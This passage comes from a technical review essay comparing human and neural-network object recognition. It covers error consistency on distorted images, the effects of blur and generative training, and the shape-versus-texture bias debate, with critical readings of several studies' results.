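All of those CNNs had learned from the same 1.2 million photographs. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models, including vision transformers, networks trained without labels and networks trained on far larger collections, on the 17 image sets of model-vs-human. Large training sets closed the gap in accuracy but only part of the gap in κ. Further scaling did not close the rest. Wolff and colleagues report a κ of 0.26 between people and ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, and put the human-human ceiling on this benchmark at 0.43.

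Large training sets also make the accuracy results harder to interpret. The web has many blurred and grainy pictures, so a model trained on billions of web images may already be familiar with test distortions that were meant to be new to it. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched a collection of 400 million captioned web images and easily found pictures with distortions like those in the standard tests. They then designed six distortions too artificial to be common online, each at five strengths.

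Nineteen students classified the distorted images in a laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to choose one of 16 categories, and earned a bonus for high accuracy. Each student classified 600 images with two of the six distortions, so the "best person" below is the best of about six people. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best listed model |
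|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures with matching colours | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Short vertical lines in place of the image | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Displaced strips and colour channels | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Overlaid geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Overlaid patches from other photographs | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

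Overall, the best model, a vision transformer called EVA-G, scored 67.5%, while the average person scored 47.0%. Models have only recently outscored people here, as the older ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. People saw each image for more than ten times the 200 milliseconds allowed in model-vs-human, so short exposure is a less plausible explanation for their lower scores.

At the highest strength, the overlaid patches hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models identify the image from bits of background instead. Their explanation is plausible, since a boat is usually on water, but they did not test it by removing the background.

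κ between models and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 (elsewhere the paper gives the range as 0 to 0.4). Li and colleagues compare this with the theoretical maximum of 1 and conclude that people and models still behave quite differently. I think the comparison is too harsh, because people do not reach 1 with one another either. How close they would come on these images is unknown, as only one person saw each image. Unequal accuracy also limits κ. For the best model on the checkerboard images, at 98.6% against the average person's 53.1%, κ could not exceed about 0.03 however humanlike its vision was. LAION-C is good evidence that models can beat people on unfamiliar distortions, but much weaker evidence about whether their errors are humanlike.

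### Whether generative training makes errors more humanlike

The classifiers described so far are *discriminative*, meaning that they learn to predict a label from an image. A *generative* model learns what images look like, usually well enough to produce new ones. Google's Imagen, for example, turns a caption into a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Researchers can also use such a model to classify a photograph. They add noise to the photograph, have the model remove it once with each category name as the caption, and pick the name that gives the best reconstruction.

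Jaini, Clark and Geirhos tested generative classifiers in *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023). Wolff and colleagues report that Imagen had a κ of 0.31 with people, the highest value then known, and an almost perfect preference for shape over texture. Jaini and colleagues suggested that the cause could be the generative objective itself or the noise used in training such models. Their suggestion bears on an old dispute about whether human vision works only from the image up to a label, or also downwards from an internal model of how scenes produce images. If generative training made a network's errors humanlike, that would be evidence that human vision also uses such an internal model.

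Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, whereas the other models on the benchmark receive 224 by 224. Shrinking discards fine detail and keeps the coarse layout, much as blurring does. To test whether this alone could explain the result, they degraded the input to an ordinary discriminative classifier without retraining it. The classifier, OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, is a vision transformer trained to match images with text. The human participants had seen the original, unblurred images.

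| Observer | κ with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 72% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 71% |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 and enlarged again | 0.35 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 72% |
| OpenCLIP, images passed through a learned filter | 0.38 | 73% |

Shrinking the images raised OpenCLIP's κ above Imagen's, and the best level of blur raised it further. Stronger blur lowered it again. Nearly all the other models tested also improved, so the effect is not specific to OpenCLIP. The optimisation that produced the learned filter could strengthen or weaken any level of detail, and it too kept mainly the coarse levels. The filter's κ of 0.38 is probably too high, because Wolff and colleagues tuned its 12,544 settings on the same set of fewer than 12,000 images that they used to test it.

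This removes the main reason for attributing Imagen's errors to generative training. The training may still have contributed, since nobody tested whether Imagen's κ would fall on full-sized images.

### Why blur might help

Wolff and colleagues attribute the effect to the loss of visual detail before signals reach the visual cortex. The eye's lens blurs the image slightly, the retina has a limited number of light-sensitive cells, and the first stages of neural processing weaken some levels of detail more than others. Psychologists measure the combined loss with striped patterns. For each stripe width, they find the lowest contrast a person can detect, and the inverse of that contrast is the person's *contrast sensitivity* at that width.

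When people have plenty of time to look, they are most sensitive to stripes of medium width. When a pattern appears only briefly, sensitivity shifts towards wide stripes, so a person who sees a photograph for 200 milliseconds gets less of its fine detail. Wolff and colleagues calculated the sensitivity curve for that duration from measurements published in 1979. The blur that best imitated the curve was about 2.5 pixels wide, the same width that had given the highest κ. Using the curve itself as the filter gave a κ of 0.365, practically the same as with the best blur.

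The agreement between two separate calculations is impressive. On this account, the network recognises objects in a fairly similar way to a person but received a sharper picture. Firestone recommended equalising this kind of handicap. If the account is right, blur should help less when people view the picture for longer. Wolff and colleagues did not test this, because people given more time make few errors, many of them random, and move their eyes around the picture.

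Part of the gain may simply reflect the closer match in accuracy. Blurring lowered the model's accuracy from 78% to 72%, exactly the human average, and the maximum possible κ is higher when accuracies match. Going by the overall averages, κ could have reached at most about 0.84 before blurring and 1 afterwards. As a share of these limits, it rose only from 33% to 37%. This calculation is rough because the benchmark computes κ separately for each distortion and strength, where the mismatch in accuracy may be larger or smaller. Matching accuracy can't be the full explanation, though, since Imagen is about as close to human accuracy as the blurred classifier, and its κ is 0.06 lower.

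### The frontier between accuracy and κ

Wolff and colleagues also worked out the highest κ that any observer could reach at each level of accuracy, given the answers that people gave on model-vs-human. They imagine an observer who gets a fixed number of images right in one condition. The average κ with the human observers is then a sum with one term for each image answered correctly, and the term is largest for images that most people recognised. The best strategy is therefore to be right on the images with the largest terms and wrong on all the others. Repeating this for every possible number of right answers, and combining the conditions, gives the frontier. (GPT-5 Pro derived the formula that makes the calculation quick, and the paper's authors take no credit for it.)

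The frontier peaks at a κ of 0.674, with an accuracy of 67%, and falls towards 0 as accuracy approaches 100%. A model could agree with people better than they agree with one another because each person's answers include lapses that nobody else shares. The imaginary observer has none of these lapses and gives the majority answer, so it is closer to most individuals than they are to each other. The human-human ceiling of 0.43 is therefore a reference point rather than a true maximum, and passing it would not make a model more humanlike than people.

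Real models may be unable to reach the frontier, because the calculation uses the human answers directly. But the calculation shows that the blurred classifier, at 0.37, still has a lot of room to improve.

Wolff and colleagues consider the trade-off fundamental and write that a machine with superhuman accuracy is "bound to use features that humans do not use". I don't think the frontier supports this, because it slopes downwards for arithmetical reasons, whatever features a machine uses. Today's superhuman models may still use features that humans don't, but κ is poorly suited to testing whether they do.

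### Models between discriminative and generative

Imagen and OpenCLIP differ in design, size and training data as well as in their objectives, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of generative training. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the objective alone. They used a type of network that assigns a probability to each combination of image and label. The logarithm of that probability splits into two parts:

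log p(image, label) = log p(label | image) + log p(image)

The first term on the right rewards the network for classifying correctly, as in an ordinary discriminative model. The second, generative term rewards it for assigning high probability to realistic images. A coefficient α sets the balance between them, from 0 for pure classification to 1 for pure generation. Chang Ortega and colleagues trained eleven networks with the same design and training images, varying α in steps of 0.1. They rescaled the generative term during training so that neither term would dominate the other.

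On model-vs-human, κ was highest for networks near the middle of the range. Networks near the middle also did best on five other comparisons with people, although the best α varied. It was about 0.3 for using the parts of an image that people find informative, and 0.8 for being unsure about the same images as people. Another of the five tested judgements of how glossy a surface looks. A 2021 study had found that a generative model predicted people's judgements of gloss better than a discriminative one, but the two models had different designs. Among networks with the same design, the purely discriminative one did better than the purely generative one, and an even mixture did best.

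The result at α = 1 deserves little weight on object-naming tasks, because that network never learned to classify. A generative component did help relative to α = 0, which is the more informative comparison.

This is consistent with the blur experiment. Wolff and colleagues showed that a model can reach Imagen's κ without generative training, while Chang Ortega and colleagues showed that some generative training raises κ when everything else stays the same. Input resolution can't explain the differences among the eleven networks, because they all received images in the same compressed form. But the generative objective may make a network rely less on fine detail. When the researchers repeatedly adjusted an image towards what a partly generative network considered probable, fine texture faded and the overall shape remained. If that is why κ rose, both studies found the same cause. This is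 my guess, and neither study tested it.

The effect is also modest in absolute terms. Even the best mixed networks had a lower κ than Imagen, a much larger model that learned from far more images and from captions. Chang Ortega and colleagues put the human ceiling at about 0.39 rather than 0.43, taking the lower value from the 2021 study.

### Mild and severe distortions give different rankings

An average over all of model-vs-human can hide the fact that a model resembles people on slightly degraded images and not on badly degraded ones. The settings of the distortions don't help to separate the two, since there is no obvious way to compare a certain amount of blur with a certain loss of contrast. In their 2026 study, Xu and colleagues graded distortions by how much they hurt people:

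difficulty score = (accuracy with distortion − accuracy without) / spread of accuracy without

The researchers first put the accuracies on a logarithmic scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The "spread" is the standard deviation across 28 measurements with undistorted images, and a more negative score means a harder condition. A clustering method then sorted the conditions into four groups: barely harder than normal, mild, severe, and so extreme that people were guessing. Some distortions that look nothing alike, such as a moderate blur and a filter that leaves only fine edges, were about equally hard.

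Xu and colleagues tested 31 models: 13 CNNs, nine models they class as vision transformers, and nine vision-language models. For each model, they averaged κ with misclassification agreement, which measures whether two observers give the same wrong label. They then divided the result by the corresponding value for pairs of people in the same condition.

| Images | Most humanlike errors | Least humanlike errors |
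|---|---|---|
| Mildly distorted | Vision-language models and CNNs | Vision transformers |
| Severely distorted | Vision-language models and vision transformers | CNNs |

The paper's introduction reverses the result for CNNs and transformers, but the abstract and the detailed results agree with the table. On mildly distorted images, the transformers were usually more accurate than the CNNs but made less humanlike errors. On severely distorted images, the CNNs' agreement with people dropped sharply, with a κ near zero under strong blur and strong noise. No model approached the human level overall, although under mild distortions several came close to it in how often their wrong labels matched people's.

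Models of the same broad type had similar profiles across the distortions, and the differences between types grew as the images became more distorted. The 2020 finding that CNNs of every design behave alike holds when they are compared with people, but other types of model have their own patterns of error.

It is less clear how much the network's design is responsible. All the CNNs and most of the transformers had learned from the standard ImageNet set, so that comparison is reasonably fair, though the transformer group includes EfficientNet, which is a CNN. The vision-language models had seen far more images, along with text, so their good results could come from the data, the text or both. But vision-language models that use a CNN to process the image were also more humanlike on mild distortions than on severe ones, which suggests that design matters. Small differences in these rankings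 are weak evidence because each condition had only four people.

### Silhouettes and the newest models tested

Most of the models above are specialised classifiers, but in August 2026 Athreya and Malladi compared people with 45 models, including 23 commercial multimodal models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their recognition test reused 80 silhouettes from the 2020 experiment and the original answers of ten people. Those people had averaged 71.9% correct. The models had to identify each object by choosing from the same 16 categories.

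Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the average person. Only four of these, all commercial models, also reached the human-human ceiling, a κ of 0.489.

| Observer | Accuracy (95% interval) | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% (69–85) | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% (69–86) | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% (66–85) | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% (77–92) | 0.493 |
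| CLIP (vision-language model) | 75.0% (66–84) | 0.453 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% (70–88) | 0.389 |
| SigLIP (vision-language model) | 83.8% (75–91) | 0.365 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% (74–91) | 0.319 |

Newer models were not reliably more humanlike. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first, but its successors 4.7 and 4.8 did much worse. Accuracy also predicted κ poorly. In 37% of model pairs, the more accurate model had the lower κ.

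Both headline counts are less certain than they sound, because they rest on only 80 images. Only about a dozen of the 34 models have a 95% interval for accuracy that lies wholly above the human average. That criterion is somewhat strict, since people and models saw the same images, but many of the "superhuman" scores here could be luck. The specialised models also had an advantage, because Athreya and Malladi fitted a simple readout for them on the other 80 silhouettes. ResNet-50 scored 74% with this readout, whereas the CNNs in the 2020 study averaged 54% without any such fitting.

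The κ values are even less certain. Based on Klein and colleagues' estimates, an interval for two single observers would be about 0.45 wide with 80 images. Using a panel of ten people as the reference, as here, should narrow it somewhat, but even the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the ceiling. Likewise, many of the 30 accurate models that fell short of the ceiling may not really differ from it. Their median κ was 78% of the ceiling, or about 0.38.

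People also vary a lot, which is another reason it would be misleading to say that only four models are humanlike. When Athreya and Malladi compared each person with the average of the other nine, κ ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. About three quarters of the models lie above the bottom of that range. Most models are less typical than the average person on this task, but at least as typical as the most unusual of the ten people.

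Even a secure result on silhouettes would not carry over to other tasks. Athreya and Malladi also had the models pick the odd one out among three colours (120 trials) and among three photographed objects (500 trials), and count the groups of coloured points in 40 scatterplots. The correlations between the models' rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62. Some of this weakness must be due to noise, especially with only 40 scatterplots, and the counting task scored models against the true number of groups rather than individual people's answers. But both odd-one-out tasks scored models against human choices, and the leaders still changed. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the most humanlike errors on silhouettes, made the typical human choice for 40% of the object triplets, compared with the 39% it would have scored by always choosing the first picture.

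## Images in which shape and texture disagree

Error consistency does not show which cues people and networks use. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) separated two cues, shape and texture, by making pictures in which they disagree, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. CNNs could recognise pictures with scrambled shapes, and they did badly on sketches, which have shape but hardly any texture. These results conflicted with many researchers' assumption at the time that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

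### A cat with elephant skin

The researchers started with 160 photographs of single objects on a white background (ten for each of 16 categories) and 48 pictures of textures (three per category). For an animal, the texture was usually a patch of skin or fur. Bottles and many other manufactured objects have no distinctive surface, so the "texture" for each was a picture crowded with objects of that kind. The researchers used only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

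They then merged pairs of pictures by *style transfer*, a method published in 2016:

1. A trained CNN processes the object photograph. The program stores activations that depend on what is where in the picture.
2. The same CNN processes the texture picture. This time the program stores only how strongly pairs of features occur together across the picture, which discards their positions.
3. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image until its activations resemble the first set and its feature statistics resemble the second.

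The set contained five images for every pairing of categories, or 1,280 in total. The analysis left out 80 of these because their shape and texture came from the same category.

Ten people classified all the images under the laboratory conditions described earlier. They had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture, and told people that no answer was right or wrong. The score is

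shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" is a shape answer and "elephant" is a texture answer. Any other answer, such as "truck", does not count.

| Observer | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

Much deeper, wider and more compact CNNs also preferred texture, as did one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

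Geirhos and colleagues checked the human result by telling new participants which cue to use. Ten people told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the first group had. Another ten, told to ignore shape and report the texture, found this extremely difficult. In a separate experiment, the researchers filled the silhouette of one object with the texture of another and left the background white. People still answered mostly by shape, while the networks' bias toward texture was weaker than before.

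### Training on restyled photographs

Training does little to make a network learn shapes if textures are enough for its task, and textures are nearly enough for classifying ImageNet photographs. BagNets are CNNs that can use only small patches of an image. A BagNet limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues made texture useless by giving every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. In the resulting set, Stylized-ImageNet, outlines still predict the label but surface patterns do not. The 9-pixel BagNet reached only 10.0% on these images, compared with 79.0% for a ResNet-50 trained on them. That ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same design trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers had restyled the training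 photographs with a different method from the one used for the test images, so the difference was not simply due to familiarity with the test's artefacts. They concluded that the texture bias comes from the training images rather than the design of CNNs.

Training on the restyled images had other benefits. A ResNet-50 trained on both the original and restyled images, then tuned on ordinary photographs, was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard version (76.7% against 76.1%) and clearly better at locating objects. The network trained only on restyled images handled all the distortions in the laboratory tests better, except blur.

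The results from Geirhos and colleagues don't fully support their claim that this robustness came from the use of shape. On a broader test with 15 kinds of corruption, the network with the 81% shape bias had an error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the standard network's 76.7. Only a network trained on both sets of images did much better, at 69.3, so the variety of its training images may have mattered as much as any reliance on shape.

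### Scores since 2018

Larger models have scored much higher. ViT-22B reached 87%, and Imagen reached 99%, above the human figure, though its low-resolution input probably helped. But scale alone does not guarantee a high score. OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 scored only about 60% despite its huge training set.

Multimodal models get some of their bias toward shape or texture from the network that processes the image. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) gave the cue-conflict images to multimodal models of the time as multiple-choice questions. Most had a shape bias between 53% and 74%. CLIP ViT-L/14, which many of them used to process images, had a shape bias of about 60% on its own.

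The wording of the question also affected shape bias. An automated search for effective prompts raised one model's shape bias from 49% to 72% with little change in accuracy. No prompt completely reversed a model's preference, but instructions didn't completely reverse people's preference either. In the 2018 experiment, people trying to report the texture still had a shape bias of about 70%.

In a related test of 2026 models, *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) merged the coarse detail of one photograph with the fine detail of another. They defined coarse and fine by spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness varies across an image. People named the object in the coarse detail 79.5% of the time. InternVL3.5-8B did so 60% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B 56%, and two Gemma 4 models 44% and 42%. Prompts that asked for the coarse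 object raised the models' rates to 68% at most.

This result suggests that current open models still depend more on fine detail than people do, but it can't replace a shape-bias score, because the thin lines of an outline are fine detail too. The figure for people also depends on viewing conditions. Coarse detail is easier to see than fine detail when a picture is small or far away, and the 54,122 participants came from 140 countries and presumably used screens of many sizes.

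### Training choices that raise the score

In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) looked for more natural ways to change the bias than training on stylised paintings, which an animal would not learn from. They suspected that random cropping contributed to texture bias. This standard training step shows the network a randomly chosen piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it. A piece from the middle of a cat contains fur but no outline. Training on central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%.

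They then altered half of the training images in simple ways, adding one change after another. All figures below are percentages, and those in the first two columns are percentages of all the cue-conflict images.

| Training of ResNet-50 (changes accumulate) | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7 | 48.4 | 19.5 | 76.6 |
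| + distorted colours | 15.3 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 76.9 |
| + blur | 17.2 | 38.8 | 30.7 | 76.8 |
| + noise | 20.1 | 35.5 | 36.1 | 75.9 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the photograph | 29.1 | 30.7 | 48.7 | 73.5 |
| + alterations to 75% of images | 33.3 | 27.1 | 55.2 | 72.0 |
| + three times as much training | 38.3 | 23.3 | 62.2 | 71.1 |

The network's design and training objective both affected the bias less than the alterations to the images did. Replacing convolution with attention, the operation vision transformers rely on, left the bias almost unchanged (20.2% against 23.2%). CORnet-S, the network modelled on the primate brain, scored 20.3%.

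Hermann and colleagues also tested whether texture-biased networks represent shape at all. They froze AlexNet and trained a simple classifier to identify the shape category of cue-conflict images from its activations. At the last convolutional layer, shape could be identified correctly in 77.9% of images and texture in 65.6%. In ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Both networks therefore contain a good deal of information about shape, much of which does not affect their answers.

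*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image networks trained with guidance from language shifted markedly towards shape, as tested on a smaller set of cue-conflict images. Chang Ortega and colleagues adjusted cue-conflict images to make them more probable under a given network. They found that this strengthened the shape in the images when they used their more generative networks, but moved the images towards texture when they used mostly discriminative ones.

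The largest effect from natural-looking changes comes from *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025). Newborns see blurred, pale, low-contrast images, and their vision takes years to mature. The researchers collected measurements of sharpness, contrast sensitivity and colour vision from birth to age 25, and degraded the training photographs to match. In one version, each pass through the training set represented two months of life, so the images gradually became clearer. All tests used undegraded images.

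On a set of 1.5 million photographs, a ResNet-50 with normal training had a shape bias of 34% and an accuracy of 63.0%. A mild version of the diet raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A medium version raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by about four points, and the strongest version raised shape bias to 90%. Showing the degraded images in random order produced a lower shape bias than showing them in developmental order.

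Lu and colleagues traced most of the effect to contrast. Training with only the contrast component gave a shape bias of 73%, compared with 41% for training with only blur. They simulated low contrast sensitivity by splitting each image into spatial frequencies and deleting the weak ones. In natural images the weak frequencies are mostly the high ones, so this also removes a lot of fine detail, as blurring does. The experiment shows that their contrast filter increases shape bias more than their blur does, but it doesn't cleanly separate the effects of contrast and sharpness.

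### Problems with the ratio

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias, 80%, as one with 80% and 20%. Yet the first model recognises the shape or the texture in only 10% of the images.

Hermann and colleagues' data contain smaller versions of this problem. Two AlexNets with different training objectives had nearly the same shape bias, 29.8% and 29.9%, but the first gave the shape for 17.5% of images and the texture for 41.2%, while the second gave them for only 12.6% and 29.5%. A rise in the score can also be misleading, because it may come mostly from a model getting worse at using texture. A ResNet-50 trained to detect how a picture had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3%, ten points higher than when trained on ordinary labels. Its shape answers barely increased,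 from 13.5% to 14.2%, while its texture answers dropped from 48.2% to 29.8%.

Kim and colleagues found a more extreme case when they gradually reduced the precision of networks' stored numbers from 32 bits to 2. The networks became worse at using both shape and texture, yet their shape bias on the cue-conflict images rose.

Shape answers more than tripled in the best results in Hermann's table, so those results are not of this kind. But anyone who reports a shape bias should also report the rates of shape and texture answers, because the ratio excludes images on which the model named neither cue. Even the standard ResNet-50 named neither on 40% of the images.

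### Problems with the images and the procedure

Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in cue-conflict images. They got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. They also agreed with each other more about shape than about texture (0.73 versus 0.29 on a version of Cohen's kappa for many raters). If people often cannot tell what the texture is, their answers will favour shape whatever they would otherwise prefer. People had identified nearly all the textures before style transfer, so the merging itself seems to have made them hard to recognise.

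The texture cues can also contain shapes. When a "bottle texture" is made of many small bottles, some of their shapes survive in the merged image. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged this, and defined texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place, which allows for small, repeated shapes. Under this definition, though, an answer counted as texture might come from a chair leg or the neck of a bottle, which most people would call part of the object's shape.

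Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. This favours texture because a CNN pools evidence from all positions. The experiment with filled silhouettes used white backgrounds and found a weaker texture preference. This suggests that the background inflated the original result, although the two kinds of image also differ in other ways.

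They also object that people answered by clicking on icons that resembled outlines, which may have nudged them towards choosing by shape. This could well have changed some uncertain answers, but it seems unlikely to account for most of a 96% shape bias, since participants had named all the categories aloud beforehand and practised on 320 ordinary photographs. Repeating the experiment with written labels would show how much the icons mattered.

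Kim and colleagues also criticize the usual practice of limiting a network's answers to the few categories in the test, since ImageNet networks choose among 1,000. With restricted answers, a group of CNNs named the shape on 20% of cue-conflict images and the texture on 30%. With all labels allowed, they named the shape on 4% and the texture on 21%. The restriction makes the networks look better at recognizing shape than they are, so this criticism supports the original claim that they prefer texture.

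### Removing cues instead of opposing them

Burgert and colleagues argue that a conflict shows which cue an observer prefers, but not which one it needs. A network might follow texture when the cues disagree and still manage well without texture when they don't. To measure this, they took 800 ordinary photographs from 16 categories and weakened one cue at a time:

- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the photograph into a grid of 3 by 3 squares and shuffled them.
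- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide.
- To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces and keeps strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds and chose from a grid of words instead of icons, with an extra button for "not clear". The table gives the percentage of its original accuracy that each observer kept. (An appendix lists some of the same figures as plain accuracies, but since people and the standard ResNet-50 were right on over 95% of the originals, the difference is small.)

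| Observer | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (recent CNN) | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| CLIP ViT (vision-language model) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when much of the texture was removed, but only 28% when local shape was removed. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. Better training substantially reduces this dependence, and the CLIP model closely matches people in every column.

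The comparison between 80% and 28% is not entirely fair, because the manipulations differ in strength. The researchers measured on a separate sample that the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape. A filter that removed four fifths of the texture might have hurt the network's performance far more, but it would also have damaged the edges.

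The other figures also require caution. The photographs were mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, so they may be unusually rich in whatever that network relies on. A network's answer counted only if its probability exceeded 50%, a rule that did not apply to people. Without this threshold, the 28% rises to 36% and the 80% to 84%.

Even so, the result for the 6 by 6 grid is hard to reconcile with a network that recognises mainly surfaces. Shuffling leaves textures such as fur intact within each piece, and 37-pixel pieces hold plenty of information. A BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches has the right label among its top five predictions for 86% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. If ResNet-50 worked the same way, shuffling should have affected it little. It may depend on arrangements larger than a single piece, or the artificial edges between pieces may interfere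 with recognition. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such edges could affect the results.

The kind of image also matters. In the same study, ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial pictures lost much more accuracy when texture was reduced, probably because a field or a housing estate seen from above has a pattern but no characteristic outline. Those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

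### A benchmark with one cue per image

Kim and colleagues built a test called REFINED-BIAS to address the problems with style transfer. Each image contains only one cue. Shape images are white contours on a black background. Texture images are rearranged patches from the inside of an object, which excludes its outline. The test has ten shape categories with distinctive forms, such as hourglass and clock, and ten texture categories with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberry and cheetah. Each category has 300 images.

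People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures, and they agreed with one another (0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture) far more than they did on the cue-conflict images.

The scoring takes account of near misses. A network ranks all its labels from most to least probable, and its *sensitivity* to a cue is the average of 1/rank for the correct label:

shape sensitivity = average of (1 / rank of the correct label) over the shape images

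texture sensitivity = the same average over the texture images

shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

A correct label scores 1 if it is ranked first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. The two sensitivities are reported alongside the ratio, so readers can no longer mistake a network that recognises nothing for one that prefers shape.

On REFINED-BIAS, a standard ResNet-50 had an almost even texture preference of 49%, compared with 77% on the cue-conflict images. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, those that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to be more sensitive to both shape and texture. Training networks to withstand adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause errors, markedly increased their shape preference on the cue-conflict images but did not change it significantly on REFINED-BIAS.

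REFINED-BIAS measures how well a network can use each cue by itself, not which cue it relies on when both are present, so a preference of 49% does not contradict the older result. The figure also depends on the choice of categories. An even balance means that hourglass outlines and strawberry surfaces were about equally easy for the network, and different categories could shift it either way. Part of the evidence for the benchmark is also somewhat circular. Kim and colleagues judged it more faithful because shape-focused training raised scores on it as they expected, but whether such training makes networks use shape is one of the things the benchmark is meant to test.

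People identified the shapes in the new images more accurately than the textures (99% against 87%), while a group of CNNs trained on ImageNet did better on the textures (63% against 46% for shapes, on average). The paper does not emphasise this difference. The networks had many more labels to choose from, which lowers both of their figures, and white lines on black are probably less familiar to them than patches of real photographs. Still, the difference appeared even on images designed to remove the flaws of the original experiment.

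### How much of the texture-bias claim survives

Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2018 that the same ResNet-50 learns to go by shape when its training images require it, and they attributed its usual preference for texture to ImageNet. The experiments on cropping and on the developmental diet have since confirmed that the training images matter most. Burgert and colleagues direct much of their argument against the idea that CNNs have a fixed, built-in preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues had already rejected that idea, though many later papers may have read their result that way.

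Their central finding also holds up. When outline and surface disagree, CNNs with standard ImageNet training follow the surface much more often than people do. This is true of many network designs, and removing the restriction on labels strengthens the finding. The size of the gap is less certain. The networks followed the outline in 22% of their choices, which background texture probably lowered. People did so in 96% of theirs, which obscure textures and outline icons may have raised.

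The experiment can't establish that these networks recognise ordinary photographs mainly by texture. BagNets show that small patches are enough to classify most of ImageNet, but not that other networks use only such patches, and the standard ResNet-50 did fairly well on images with smoothed surfaces. "Local features" describes ResNet-50's cues better than "texture" does. Much of the dispute is about the word "texture", since Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of small bottles as texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count each bottle's contour as local shape.

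A high shape bias does not make a model humanlike either. ViT-22B scores 87%, but its κ with people is far below the κ between people. Lu and colleagues tested networks on scenes whose elements together form a large abstract shape, such as the outline of an animal. The ResNet-50 trained on stylised images named the shape in only 14% of them, not much more than the 9% for an ordinary ResNet-50, while the network with the strongest developmental diet named it in 36%. One reason for such results may be that "shape" in the cue-conflict images includes the contours inside an object as well as its silhouette. A network that recognises a cat's ear can therefore give the shape answer without using the outline of the whole cat.

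## Recognising objects by their overall shape

A cat's outline contains two kinds of information. *Local shape* is the form of single edges and parts, such as a pointed ear or a curved tail. *Configural shape* is the way the parts fit together, with the ears on the head and the head and tail at opposite ends of the body. People immediately recognise a stick figure, which keeps a person's configural shape but almost none of the local shape. A heap of doll parts has the local shape of a person but not the configural shape.

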